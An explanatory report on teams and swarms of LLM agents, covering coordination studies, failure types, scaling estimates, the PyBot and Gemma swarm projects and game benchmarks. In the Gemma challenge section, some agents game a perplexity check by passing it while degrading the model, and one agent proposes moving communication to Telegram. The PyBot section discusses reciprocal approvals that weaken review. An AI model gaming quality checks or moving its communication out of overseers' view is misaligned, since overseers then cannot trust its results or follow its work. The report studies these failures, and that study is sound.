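Financial questions divide easily among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while a second searches company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because it often takes only a few steps, each dependent on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although only the third agent's work was necessary. An orchestrator that could do short tasks itself, as Kimi can, would avoid much of this unnecessary work.

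Teams also tended not to help when a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues consider this their best-supported finding, but six benchmarks are too few to fix the threshold precisely. Decentralized teams did slightly better than the single agent on office tasks, even though it already solved 62.9% of them, and centralized teams did worse on command-line tasks, even though it solved only 34.4%. The researchers' statistical model correctly predicted the best structure in 87% of cases not used to fit it, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates.

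### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues used records of the runs to estimate how much extra work failures caused in each type of team. They report this as an error amplification factor, which was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralized teams. The difference in failure rates was much smaller. Independent teams failed at 63% of tasks and single agents at 53%, a ratio of only 1.2. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for other differences between the structures, the factor didn't reliably predict success.

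Debate and an orchestrator each reduced how often agents overlooked facts they had established earlier. The rate was 16% to 25% for single agents and 24.1% for independent teams, but 11.2% for teams that debated and 8.3% for teams with an orchestrator. Both arrangements give an agent the chance to notice what another has left out. However, misread messages, conflicting assignments and similar failures rose from 1.8% in teams with only an orchestrator to 12.4% in hybrid teams, which combined an orchestrator with debate.

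We can't infer much about MAKER, the voting system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, from the independent teams' results. MAKER's agents didn't talk to each other either, but its harness compared their answers at every move.

### Whether this carries over to open-weight models

All nine models were closed, with three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The three families responded to the team structures in broadly similar ways, which is some reason to expect the same of open-weight models. The losses on crafting also came largely from the structure of the task, which would be the same for open-weight models.

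A weaker model might gain more from a team because it has more room to improve, but it also has to follow the procedures for working in one. *MASLab* (2025) tested the open-weight Qwen-2.5-14B with a method in which the model first recruits a set number of agents in a prescribed format. Formatting errors caused 53% of the failures on a general-knowledge test and 57% on mathematics problems. This problem is probably smaller now, because the model is old and small by 2026 standards and a harness can now force a model's output into a valid format.

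Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each has too few tokens left to reason with. The number of turns in their study grew faster than the number of agents, and they extrapolate to about 157 turns for a team of ten. A budget of 4,800 tokens would then leave about 31 per turn. This limit applies less to self-hosted swarms, because an operator who runs his own server for days can allow every agent millions of tokens.

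The study also found that, on web research, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers, in all three model families. Results from Cursor's SQLite project and *SwarmBench* instead favored a strong orchestrator. But workers doing web research have to judge for themselves which pages to trust, whereas Cursor's workers received well-defined pieces of a program.

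### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues catalogued the failures of earlier teams in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), they examined more than 200 tasks in seven frameworks, which are ready-made harnesses for teams, and identified fourteen types of failure. The types fall into three groups, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their shares as 41.8% for poor specification or design, 36.9% for misalignment between agents and 21.3% for inadequate checking.

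An agent that keeps repeating a step without making progress belongs to the first group. This was one of the most common failures when *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the catalogue to its own agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples of the other two groups from teams that made forecasts. In one team, a failure between agents occurred when they criticized each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence.

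*The Six Sigma Agent* recounts that Cemri and colleagues argued better models alone would not remove these failures, since even capable people can fail in a badly structured organization. Changes to the harness have dealt with some of them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classes three of the fourteen types, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, as problems of agents that share a single process. These three are not team failures when each agent has its own context, although a single agent can still repeat steps. Separate contexts bring other problems. For example, an agent may never find out that another has the ability it needs.

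Misalignment between agents has persisted through several generations of models. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that agents that coordinated found more software vulnerabilities than those that did not. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports that on other tasks, Anthropic's agents conformed to each other, kept decisive evidence to themselves or failed to combine their work. *ToMAS* (2026) notes that agents often exchange messages successfully but still fail to put the information together.

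### Sharing progress on a task that can't be split

Park and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, tested a leaderless team in which every agent works on the whole task. The agents run on the same model and share a folder and a log. Each first claims an approach that no other agent has taken, then posts its results and failures. An agent may adopt another's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and must then keep some variation of its own. The researchers compared the result from a team of k agents with the best result from k agents that could not communicate.

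On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, teams of three agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 4.6% of games, against 1.4% for the best of three separate agents. Teams of five solved 8.0%, against 2.2% for the best of five. Matching the team of three would take 13 separate agents, and matching the team of five would take 33. These games are now easy for stronger models, so the comparison needed a weaker one. The gains came from only four of the 25 games. In one of them, LP85, none of 64 single agents reached the end, while teams of five did so in 65% of attempts.

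Giving the single agent five times as many moves did not close the gap on the two games where the researchers tried it. The agent never finished the first game, and no more than 10% of its attempts reached even the middle levels of LP85. When five agents shared one agent's normal number of moves, they did worse than the single agent.

Sharing progress can help even when the steps have to happen in order. Suppose a task takes three successive improvements. Agent A would need 1, 6 and 2 hours to find them, and agent B would need 5, 1 and 4. Working alone, A finishes in 9 hours and B in 10. If they share each improvement as soon as one of them finds it, A finds the first after 1 hour, B finds the second an hour later and A finds the third 2 hours after that, for a total of 4 hours.

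If m improvements each take one agent h hours on average, k agents that share them freely take about m × h / k hours. Park and colleagues derive this by assuming that discoveries arrive at random at a constant rate, and they present it as an illustration, not a claim about real agents. If the agents drift toward the same ideas and amount to only g independent searchers, the time rises to m × h / g, so five agents that all copy one approach are no faster than one agent.

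A harness can guard against this by making each agent claim a different approach, as Park and colleagues did. It can also put an orchestrator in charge of the search. The orchestrator sees the overall results and can start new lines of work, while each searching agent has its own branch of the code and sees only its own history.

The teams also did well on jobs that lasted for days. In one, agents had to shrink a program that recognizes handwritten digits while keeping it at least 99.4% accurate. After 96 hours, four communicating agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had reduced it to 1,957 bytes. The best of four agents working separately reached 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461. One of the team's agents had fallen behind with its own design, but combining that design with part of another agent's produced a smaller program than either agent had managed.

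### When sharing doesn't pay

In the digit task, the team was behind for about the first hour. On ARC-AGI-3, separate agents were ahead until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens, more than 80 times the reasoning budget of a whole team in the study by Kim and colleagues. That study may therefore have measured mostly the early phase, when coordination hurts more than it helps, though its tasks and models were different.

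Agents also need a way to recognize progress before they can share it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents can't consult the official grader while they work, and their own checks may miss requirements. Two communicating agents solved 60.7% of tasks, compared with 62.4% for two separate attempts and 52.5% for a single attempt. The gap between communicating agents and separate attempts is small, and the separate attempts had an advantage because the grader picked the better one afterwards.

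Other comparisons at equal compute have also given mixed results. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team with separate planning and execution roles had no measurable advantage over a single agent given the same number of model calls. Even with two to three times the compute, the team only matched the single agent.

*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent on equal budgets, using Claude Opus 5.5 for both. With $300 for each side, the team sped up a program to 2.13 times its original speed, and the single agent reached 1.65 times. In a second test, both sides tried to speed up software that runs a language model on two Macs, and their results were close after $200. The single agent did better on the workload it had been optimizing for, while the team did better on two workloads that neither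 side had seen. The single agent had mostly made small adjustments that suited its own workload, so agents working to improve a score can also end up with gains that don't carry over.

### What a thousand agents would add

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has estimated how quickly the benefit of extra agents declines. Economists describe the same problem in human teams with the formula

output of n agents = output of one agent × n^λ

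Suppose a team's output is proportional to the number of agents raised to the power λ. If λ is 1, doubling the number of agents doubles the output. If λ is below 1, output grows more slowly than the team because agents increasingly duplicate or obstruct each other's work. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, similar to estimates for people. At λ = 0.6, ten agents produce about 4 times as much as one, a hundred about 16 times, and a thousand about 63 times.

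| Agents | Output at λ = 0.5 | Output at λ = 0.6 | Output at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 63 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 251 | 631 |

At λ = 0.6, each of a thousand agents contributes about 6% of what it would produce alone. The formula describes a smooth decline in each agent's contribution, but some teams do worse after a certain size. In tests by Kim and colleagues with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. Token use doesn't show which team size produced the best applications, though.

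If a self-hosted server is already at full capacity, ten times as many agents would each run at a tenth of the speed. With λ = 0.6, the larger swarm would do about 40% (10^0.6 × 0.1) of the smaller one's work in the same time. The loss would be smaller if agents spent much of their time waiting for tools.

### Ability or speed

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Noam Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI, credited most of the result to a very powerful new model and less than 10% to the multi-agent method. He said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because such runs are so expensive. Understanding AI suggests that Brown may have meant that one agent could have solved the problem eventually, and that the swarm mainly saved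 time.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report published with the model, partly supports this view. According to Understanding AI, most of the improvement came from increasing the team from one agent to ten. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

The results from Park and colleagues are hard to explain by speed alone. A single agent failed all 64 attempts at LP85, which would happen about 5% of the time if its chance of success were 4.6%. At that rate, five agents working separately would succeed only 21% of the time, far below the team's 65%. On another task, packing irregular pieces into a small rectangle, the best single agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.893 in runs of up to 72 hours, while a team of four reached 0.922. A single agent might have matched the team with more time, but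 its progress had largely stopped.

These findings are compatible with the system card, because its comparison of 10, 30 and 100 agents doesn't include a single agent with unlimited time. The first few agents may add ability by getting each other past obstacles, while later ones mostly save time. So far the evidence for this comes from a handful of tasks and closed models.

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams with four or five workers wrote better programs than a single agent but cost more and took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long. They were slowest when the lead agent had to wait for its workers. The teams also made more than twice as many tool calls, so part of the improvement may come from doing more work.

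On jobs that take weeks, a team's speed can determine whether the work gets finished at all. At λ = 0.6, a hundred agents would need just under four days for work that takes one agent 60 days. If the single agent tends to lose track of its goal after a week, only the team is likely to finish.

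## PyBot: DeepSeek agents build a program over nine days

From 5 to 13 November 2026, Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts many open-weight models, had a swarm of DeepSeek agents write a chatbot called PyBot. *1 000 IA ont codé un chatbot* (Rozier, 2026) puts the number of agents at 1,000. DeepSeek's main models are open-weight, so PyBot is a closer example of what a self-hosted swarm could do than the work of the large teams of OpenAI and Anthropic agents.

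PyBot itself contains no AI. It consists of ordinary program instructions, like ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that looked for phrases such as "I am" and put the user's words into a prepared reply. A larger program of this kind can have many more patterns, as well as tables of facts and routines for arithmetic.

Writing a good chatbot is a broad goal, since people can disagree about what makes one good. Hugging Face made the goal measurable by testing the program's performance and allowing no change that worsened the result.

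### From a proposal to a merge

The agents shared a *repository*, which holds a program's files and a record of every change. In a shared repository, an agent copies the main version, edits the copy and opens a *merge request*, a proposal to add its edits to the main version.

Suppose an agent notices that PyBot can't name the day after Friday. It first posts on the swarm's message board to ask whether anyone else is working on dates. If nobody is, it writes a function for weekdays, tries it out on its own copy and opens a request. Three rules then apply:

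- Another agent has to approve the request.
- An agent can have only two requests open at a time, so if this is its second, it can't open a third yet.
- The change must not lower PyBot's measured performance.

An approved request goes into a *merge queue*, which tests each change on top of those ahead of it, because changes that work separately can fail together. For example, while the weekday function was waiting for approval, another agent may have renamed a function it relies on. If the weekday function passes, it becomes part of the main version, which every other agent will copy from then on. If it fails, its author has to repair it.

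The repository held the state of the project, as the harness had done in the Towers of Hanoi run. An agent that had lost track, or a new one with no history, could start from the current main version.

### A merge every minute and a half

The agents made over 8,500 merges in nine days, or about one every 90 seconds. While one agent spent an hour on a change, the others would merge about 39 changes. If any of those altered the same lines, there would be a *merge conflict*, and some agent would have to decide which version to keep or how to combine them.

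If each of m other merges has an independent chance q of conflicting with a change, the chance of at least one conflict is

1 − (1 − q)^m

The table uses the actual average rate of merging and an assumed value for q of one in a thousand.

| Time until the change merges | Other merges in that time | Chance of a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 | 0.7% |
| 1 hour | 39 | 4% |
| 8 hours | 315 | 27% |
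| 1 day | 944 | 61% |
| 2 days | 1,889 | 85% |

Large changes are therefore hard to make in a busy repository, even if each agent is careful. PyBot grew by an average of about 75 lines per merge, which suggests that most changes were small, but conflicts were still one of the swarm's main problems. Conflicts also tend to cluster more than the formula assumes. In Cursor's older swarm, thousands of them involved a single file.

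Limiting each agent to two open requests helps keep the wait short. A thousand agents can have at most 2,000 requests open, which the queue would clear in about two days at the average rate. If each agent could open ten, a full queue would take more than ten days to clear, longer than the experiment lasted. But on the assumptions above, two days is already long enough for most changes to run into a conflict, so a limit of one might have worked better when many agents were active.

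Agents also lost time waiting for tools. For example, if measuring PyBot's performance took ten minutes and the merge queue tested one change at a time, it could merge at most 144 changes a day. Testing several changes together is faster, but one bad change can then hold up the others. If 95% of changes are good, a batch of ten passes only about 60% of the time.

In a swarm that spends much of its time waiting, more ordinary processors for running tests may do more good than more GPUs.

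### Messages and memory

The agents sent about 175,000 messages, or roughly 21 for each merge. Writing them took 6% of the tokens the agents generated, but reading them could have taken far more. If the average message had 300 tokens, all the messages would total 52.5 million tokens, enough to fill the 262,144-token window of Qwen3.8-27B 200 times. Each agent must therefore have missed most of what the others wrote.

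About 12% of the messages, or 21,000, got no answer. Many probably needed none, such as announcements that a repair was finished. An unanswered warning about a conflict would matter more. If an agent needs replies from three others before it can continue, and each replies 88% of the time, it will get all three only about 68% of the time. A harness can set a deadline after which the agent proceeds without the missing replies or asks another agent.

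The summaries that agents wrote for compaction made up 23% of the generated tokens, almost four times the share that messages took. At that rate, if a summary had 5,000 tokens, an agent would have generated only about 17,000 other tokens between one summary and the next, a small part of a window with room for hundreds of thousands. Most of the rest would have been text that the agent had read, such as program files, test results and messages.

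Larger context windows would reduce the need for compaction, and so would tools that return less text. An agent checking whether a test passed does not need the full log. Better separation between parts of the program would also help, because an agent could then work on the weekday code without reading the arithmetic code.

The 6% figure also allows a very rough estimate of the computing power involved. If messages averaged 300 tokens, the agents would have generated about 875 million tokens in total, or 1,100 per second over the nine days. That is about one token per second for each of 1,000 agents, and less than the 2,000 per second of the hypothetical server described earlier. If messages averaged 1,000 tokens, the rate would be about 3,800 per second. An operator would need more computing power than these output rates suggest, because the server would also have to process everything the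 agents read and keep or recompute their caches while they waited.

### Reviews by other agents

In PyBot, some pairs of agents approved each other's requests, but an approval is only useful if the reviewer might have refused. The rules gave agents a reason to approve, since an agent with two open requests can't submit more work until one is resolved. Two agents at this limit can help each other by approving quickly, even if neither has proposed a deal.

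Reciprocal approvals aren't necessarily careless, since two agents that work on the same part of a program may well be the best reviewers of each other's code. But the server can't distinguish an expert review from a favour by looking at who approved what. It could instead assign reviewers at random. Two agents in a swarm of 1,000 would then rarely review each other, but many reviewers would be unfamiliar with the code. Requiring one approval from an agent that works on the same part of the program and one from a random agent would combine the advantages but double the number of reviews.

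Random assignment does not remove mistakes that all agents share. If 5% of requests contain a serious error and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, 1% of requests get through with one. Suppose instead that the reviewers run on the same weights as the agents that submitted the requests, can't recognize half of the errors, and catch 80% of the rest. Then 3% get through with an error. Over 8,500 merges, that means about 255 serious errors instead of 85.

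Reviewers can also test a paper's results themselves. The Russian article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) describes an experiment on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing scientific papers, where nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories published 936 studies between 19 August and 12 November 2026. One laboratory started a journal in which agents were the authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers examined the code behind each paper and reran the experiments on the original data, which revealed errors they could not have found by reading the manuscript. Agents also publicly withdrew mistaken claims, sometimes before the paper appeared, and gave failed experiments the same standing as successful ones.

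Two AI judges then compared 202 of the agents' papers with recent papers by people, without knowing which were which. They gave the agents' papers higher marks for experimental rigour (9.02 against 7.00 out of 10) and for keeping claims within the evidence (9.32 against 7.23). The human papers scored higher on novelty (7.45 against 7.05) and significance (7.34 against 7.04). AI judges may favour the way language models write, which makes the large differences less convincing. The lower marks for novelty fit the researchers' observation that agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. People set the general directions and the budgets, and afterwards had to sort through the papers to find the important ones.

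Rerunning an experiment takes more work than approving a request, but the extra work is easier to justify for a paper than for 75 lines of code. PyBot's performance test automated some of this checking. It could show that a change had not lowered the score, but a reviewer would still have to notice if the new code duplicated an existing function or worked only for the examples in the test.

### What 640,000 lines amount to

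The finished application had about 640,000 lines of code, which is only 640 lines per agent over nine days. At ten tokens per line, a single agent generating 100 tokens per second could output the whole program in under 18 hours. Most of the swarm's effort evidently went into other work, including discarded versions, reviews, repairs and rereading code.

More code can also mean a worse program. Cursor's improved swarm rebuilt SQLite with a quarter as many lines as its older swarm, and scored higher. A chatbot without a language model is especially likely to grow, because its developers can always add another pattern and reply. These additions don't help it answer questions they don't cover.

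The number of merges has a similar weakness. PyBot's rules barred changes that lowered the score but allowed changes that left it the same, so agents could have merged thousands of changes that made no measurable difference.

Hugging Face therefore compared PyBot with SmolLM-360M, one of its own small language models. Rozier describes PyBot as a rival to a small model. SmolLM-360M has 360 million parameters, 75 times fewer than the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that fits on a consumer graphics card. It is a modest standard in 2026, but a reasonable one for a program that cannot learn from text. SmolLM learned patterns of language from a huge amount of writing, whereas the agents had to write explicit instructions for everything PyBot can do.

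How impressive this is depends on the test questions. If agents see whether each merge raised or lowered the score, they can gradually fit the program to the test, even if they never see the questions. SmolLM's developers trained it for general use, so the program and SmolLM could have the same score and still differ greatly in an ordinary conversation. Cursor avoided this problem in the SQLite project by using hidden tests.

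The comparison also can't show how much the swarm contributed. Testing that would require giving a single DeepSeek agent, or a team of ten, the same goal and the same nine days. By Ord's formula with λ at 0.6, a thousand agents produce about 16 times as much as ten. If the ten reached a similar score, most of the thousand would have added code and messages but done little to improve the result.

### The Gemma challenge

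Earlier in 2026, Hugging Face had tried a looser form of cooperation. Together with Google's Gemma team, it invited people to send their agents to help make the open-weight model Gemma 4 E4B generate text faster. Over 100 agents took part for six days. They ran on different models and had different owners, who could follow the work and step in. Some ran on the closed model Claude Fable 5, so the challenge is weaker evidence about open-weight models than PyBot is.

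Hugging Face gave the agents a goal, rules and a way to measure speed, but let them divide the work themselves. Each agent could write and delete freely in its own storage folder. A central folder held the instructions, message board, shared files and list of results. Agents could change it only through a server that allowed certain actions, such as posting a message or submitting a result. A confused or hostile agent could therefore destroy its own files but not other agents' work.

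The agents soon formed groups around particular ideas and labelled their submissions to show which earlier work they had built on. Agents without much computing power did research and corrected code, while agents with GPUs ran the experiments. When one agent asked the others to move to the messaging service Telegram, another intervened to stop the move.

After 1,300 messages and almost 500 submissions, the fastest version of the model generated 491.8 tokens per second, up from about 100. It reached 487.6 on a private set of prompts, so the speed did not depend on the particular public prompts. But much of the gain came from changes that reduced quality.

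To prevent this, Hugging Face had set a limit on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts a given text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln(p) over all tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. If that probability is always one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Better predictions bring the perplexity closer to 1. The text came from a larger Gemma model, so a version of the small model that still predicted the text well had, in theory, kept its abilities.

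Some agents stayed under the limit while damaging the model. The fastest submission removed whole layers and part of the vocabulary. Removing a word that rarely appears in the reference text barely changes the average, even if the model needs that word to answer other questions. The submission lost 15 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and 40 on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. It also used a small model for speculative decoding that its makers had trained on the kind of mathematics and science prompts in the challenge.

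Other agents objected that submissions could pass the quality check without preserving quality. They asked for a stricter check and limited themselves to changes that left the model's output intact. Hugging Face then also tested the top submissions on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The fastest version without a loss of quality reached 315 tokens per second, about a threefold gain, compared with the fivefold gain on the original measure.

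Before the small model began guessing the next tokens, the software ran a preparatory pass over many positions in the text. That version depended on the agents' discovery that only one of these positions mattered, and that its calculation was the same as an ordinary guessing step. The agents moved that calculation into the main loop and recorded the entire loop as a single instruction for the GPU, which removed a lot of overhead.

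However, the agents explored only a few kinds of improvement. For example, they avoided writing their own methods for compressing the weights and did not try to rebuild the serving software. Hugging Face suspects that the models tended not to explore, and that the message board made this worse. New agents read about the first successful ideas, worked on similar ones and posted their results, which the next agents read. Separate channels for different topics might slow this narrowing. A self-hosted swarm that runs on one model could be more prone to it than the mixture of models in the Gemma challenge.

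| Project | Agents | Duration | Messages | Work produced | Messages per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyBot | 1,000 | 9 days | 175,000 | over 8,500 merges | 21 |
| Gemma challenge | over 100 | 6 days | 1,300 | almost 500 submissions | 3 |
| alphaXiv | nearly 1,000 | 12 weeks | 9,500 | 936 papers | 10 |

PyBot's agents sent far more messages for each piece of work than agents in the other projects did, probably because they were all editing one program. A new function has to fit with what 999 other agents are doing, while a paper or a submission to the Gemma challenge can stand alone.

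### Agents or server rules

PyBot's server kept the program working with little cooperation from the agents. It blocked any change that lowered the score, even if the agent proposing it had forgotten the goal, and it limited each agent to two requests. Part of the goal was stored in the test, so the swarm's nine-day run is weaker evidence of a shared goal in the agents' plans than it first appears.

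The server's queue put changes in order, but it did not determine which features PyBot needed, such as knowledge of weekdays. A limit on each agent's requests also doesn't stop different agents from doing the same thing. Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* describes one of the company's software projects, where someone had asked for a routine code change for many different models. Thirty-nine contributors each sent a request for a different model, all with nearly identical structure. Even if every contributor had obeyed PyBot's limit, the maintainers would still have had 39 requests to review. One contributor with an overview could have combined the changes into a single request, or at least agreed on the pattern first.

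To avoid such waste, agents have to coordinate by themselves or have an orchestrator do it for them. The Gemma challenge offers some evidence that agents can coordinate by themselves. They formed groups and shared out the computing work without being told to, and some detected that the quality check was failing. But people had to change the check. Until they did, agents that prioritized quality could only restrain their own behavior, while the others stayed at the top of the list.

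Noam Brown of OpenAI has long thought that research on teams of agents relied on too much hand-holding, which would not work for larger teams. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents and gives them messaging tools, and that the models then choose a structure to suit the task. Brown's objection applies best to harnesses that assign every agent a fixed role. PyBot's limits instead control access to something the agents share and leave each agent's plan alone. They work for ten agents or a thousand, including models that have had no training in cooperation.

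An experimenter could measure what the agents contributed by running the same swarm with the message board off and all the server rules in place. If the score rose just as quickly, most of the coordination came from the rules. A second run could keep the board but remove the request limit and the need for approval. An operator with his own server would need only electricity and time to do both, preferably with fewer agents and a test they can't see. He could also repeat both runs with models trained to communicate. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) tries to make that training affordable on small budgets.

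## Teams without a leader in simulated worlds

PyBot's server kept the program working whether or not the agents cooperated. Games and simulated societies usually provide less of this help, so they show more clearly what agents can arrange among themselves without a leader. Researchers can also repeat a game with one condition changed and measure the difference.

### Three agents in a survival game

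*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in ALEM, a survival game for three agents. The agents gather wood and stone, make tools, find food, fight monsters and descend through nine levels. One is a forager, one a miner and one a warrior. Any agent can attempt any job, but on the Hard setting an agent succeeds at another role's job only 10% of the time. A game lasts up to 10,000 turns and ends early if all three agents die.

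Every turn, each agent receives a text describing the nearby terrain, its own health and supplies, its teammates' positions and the last eight turns. It chooses one action and can also send its teammates a message of up to 400 characters. To remember older events, it can write a private note of up to 1,000 characters.

Some trees, ores, building sites and monsters need several agents. In a *synchronous* task, two or three agents have to act on the same target in the same turn. In a *handover*, one agent starts the job and another has to finish it before a deadline, which is three to six turns on Hard. The game reassigns these requirements each time, so agents can't memorize them.

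Handovers are easier than synchronous tasks because the second agent has several turns in which to act. Suppose each agent has an independent one-half chance of being ready in any given turn. Three agents will then all be ready in the same turn one time in eight, while a second agent with three turns to complete a handover will succeed seven times in eight. Messages can greatly improve the odds on synchronous tasks by letting agents agree on when to act instead of relying on chance.

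A team earns a base score for ordinary achievements, such as making a pickaxe, and a coordination score for achievements that involve cooperation. Both are percentages of the maximum reward.

### Gemma and Qwen against closed models and trained players

Each team consisted of three copies of one model, with no training in the game. The researchers ran the open-weight models themselves on three Nvidia A100 GPUs, where 20 games took 10 to 30 hours. The table gives some of the scores on Hard.

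| Team | Parameters (active) | Base | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not public | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | not public | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31bn | 7.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 26bn (4bn) | 5.9% | 9.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27bn | 7.5% | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 35bn (3bn) | 6.3% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27bn | 5.1% | 8.1% | 6.4% |
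| Qwen3.5-122B | 122bn (10bn) | 4.7% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35bn (3bn) | 2.9% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Trained game-playing agents | – | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Three people | – | 24.4% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

The trained agents are neural networks that learned this one game by trial and error over a billion steps. Gemini cooperated as well as they did on Hard without any practice, but on Easy it scored 18.0% for coordination and they scored 22.0%. Gemma-4-31B's coordination score on Hard was half of Gemini's, but higher than the 5.6% reached by agents trained for 100 million steps. The three people had written the paper, so they knew the game well. They played only 455 turns, while Gemini's games lasted about 1,100 on average.

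Models that played the game well did not necessarily work well as a team. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest base score of the language models but coordinated worse than all the open-weight models in the table. Its agents traded supplies more often than any other team's but revived fallen teammates half as often as Gemini's.

Larger open-weight models did not always do better. Qwen3.5-122B scored about the same as Qwen3.5-27B, perhaps because it uses only 10 billion parameters per token while the smaller model uses all 27 billion. Training made a clearer difference. Qwen3.6-35B scored nearly twice as much as Qwen3.5-35B, which has the same number of total and active parameters. But very small models did badly, and the smallest Gemma scored only 2.7% in total.

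Formatting errors also affect the ranking. Gemma-4-26B gave a valid action only about 62% of the time, and an agent that repeatedly fails to give one stands still for that turn. Even so, the model had the highest coordination score of any open-weight model, so a harness that enforces the right format might raise its score further.

Making cooperation harder lowered the trained agents' total from 21.4% on Easy to 15.3% on Hard. The language models averaged about 6% at every setting, which suggests that most of them cooperated too rarely for the difficulty to matter.

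### Messages, written plans and mixed teams

Tessera and colleagues then removed parts of the harness from the best closed and the best open-weight team, and measured coordination on Hard again.

| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 17.5% | 8.8% |
| No messages | 5.3% | 3.8% |
| No private notes | 13.1% | 8.6% |
| Minimal reasoning (Gemini) or none (Gemma) | 9.7% | 5.5% |

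Messages mattered most, and Gemini used them better than Gemma did. About 36% of Gemini's messages coordinated the timing of actions, compared with 22% of Gemma's. The models rarely discussed anything. Fewer than 2% of messages contained a question, and most were statements of intent or instructions to a teammate.

Gemini also benefited more from its notes, probably because it used them to plan. An ordered plan appeared in 69% of Gemini's notes and 33% of Gemma's, which mostly repeated the agent's position and condition. Gemma did plan in its reasoning, but in 40% of those turns it put no plan in its notes or messages. The harness builds a new prompt every turn, so a plan that exists only in the reasoning is easily lost. Asking the model to write down its next three steps would take few tokens and might help, although the study did not test this.

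Teams of different models coordinated worse. All six mixed teams had lower coordination scores than the same models averaged in teams of their own copies, by a mean of 3.3 percentage points, though the mixed teams' base scores were usually slightly higher. A team with Gemini as the warrior and two Gemma models scored 5.0% for coordination, and 8.6% after the three swapped roles, while uniform teams of these models averaged 11.9%. Six teams is a small sample, but the result favours running a self-hosted swarm on one set of weights. Shared weights cause shared mistakes in a vote, but they may also help agents anticipate each other.

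### Five tasks with a narrow view

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, gave agents much less information. Their benchmark is also called SwarmBench, but it is separate from the test of orchestrators in which Kimi K2.5 did poorly. Each agent sees only the 5 × 5 block of grid squares around it, so its teammates and the target may be out of sight. It remembers its last five views by default and can send short anonymous messages to nearby agents.

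The five tasks imitate animal groups. Agents have to corner prey (*pursuit*), switch states together like fireflies (*synchronization*), carry food to a nest (*foraging*), move as a flock (*flocking*) and push a heavy obstacle out of an exit (*transport*). Thirteen models from 2025 or earlier played each task five times, for 100 rounds.

No model was best at everything. Models generally scored highest on flocking. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini did well at pursuit and foraging, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well at synchronization. Only o4-mini and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 moved the irregular obstacle in the transport task, which requires several agents to push together in the right direction.

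The agents often crowded into one area and blocked each other's way to the food. Some formed a group that communicated well among themselves but never told the other agents what they knew. Agents that stayed in one area for a long time forgot where the nest was and had to find it again. Ruan and colleagues link this forgetting to the five-view memory, which a harness could easily extend.

Widening each agent's view from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 squares raised most scores, but widening it to 7 × 7 added little and slightly lowered the transport score. Adding agents helped when they had to push an obstacle, but they got in each other's way when foraging. Messages often influenced an agent's next move, but their content was only weakly related to the group's success. In ALEM, by contrast, removing messages cut coordination by more than half. Every teammate there received each message along with the sender's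 name, and agents could use messages to name a target that the others could find.

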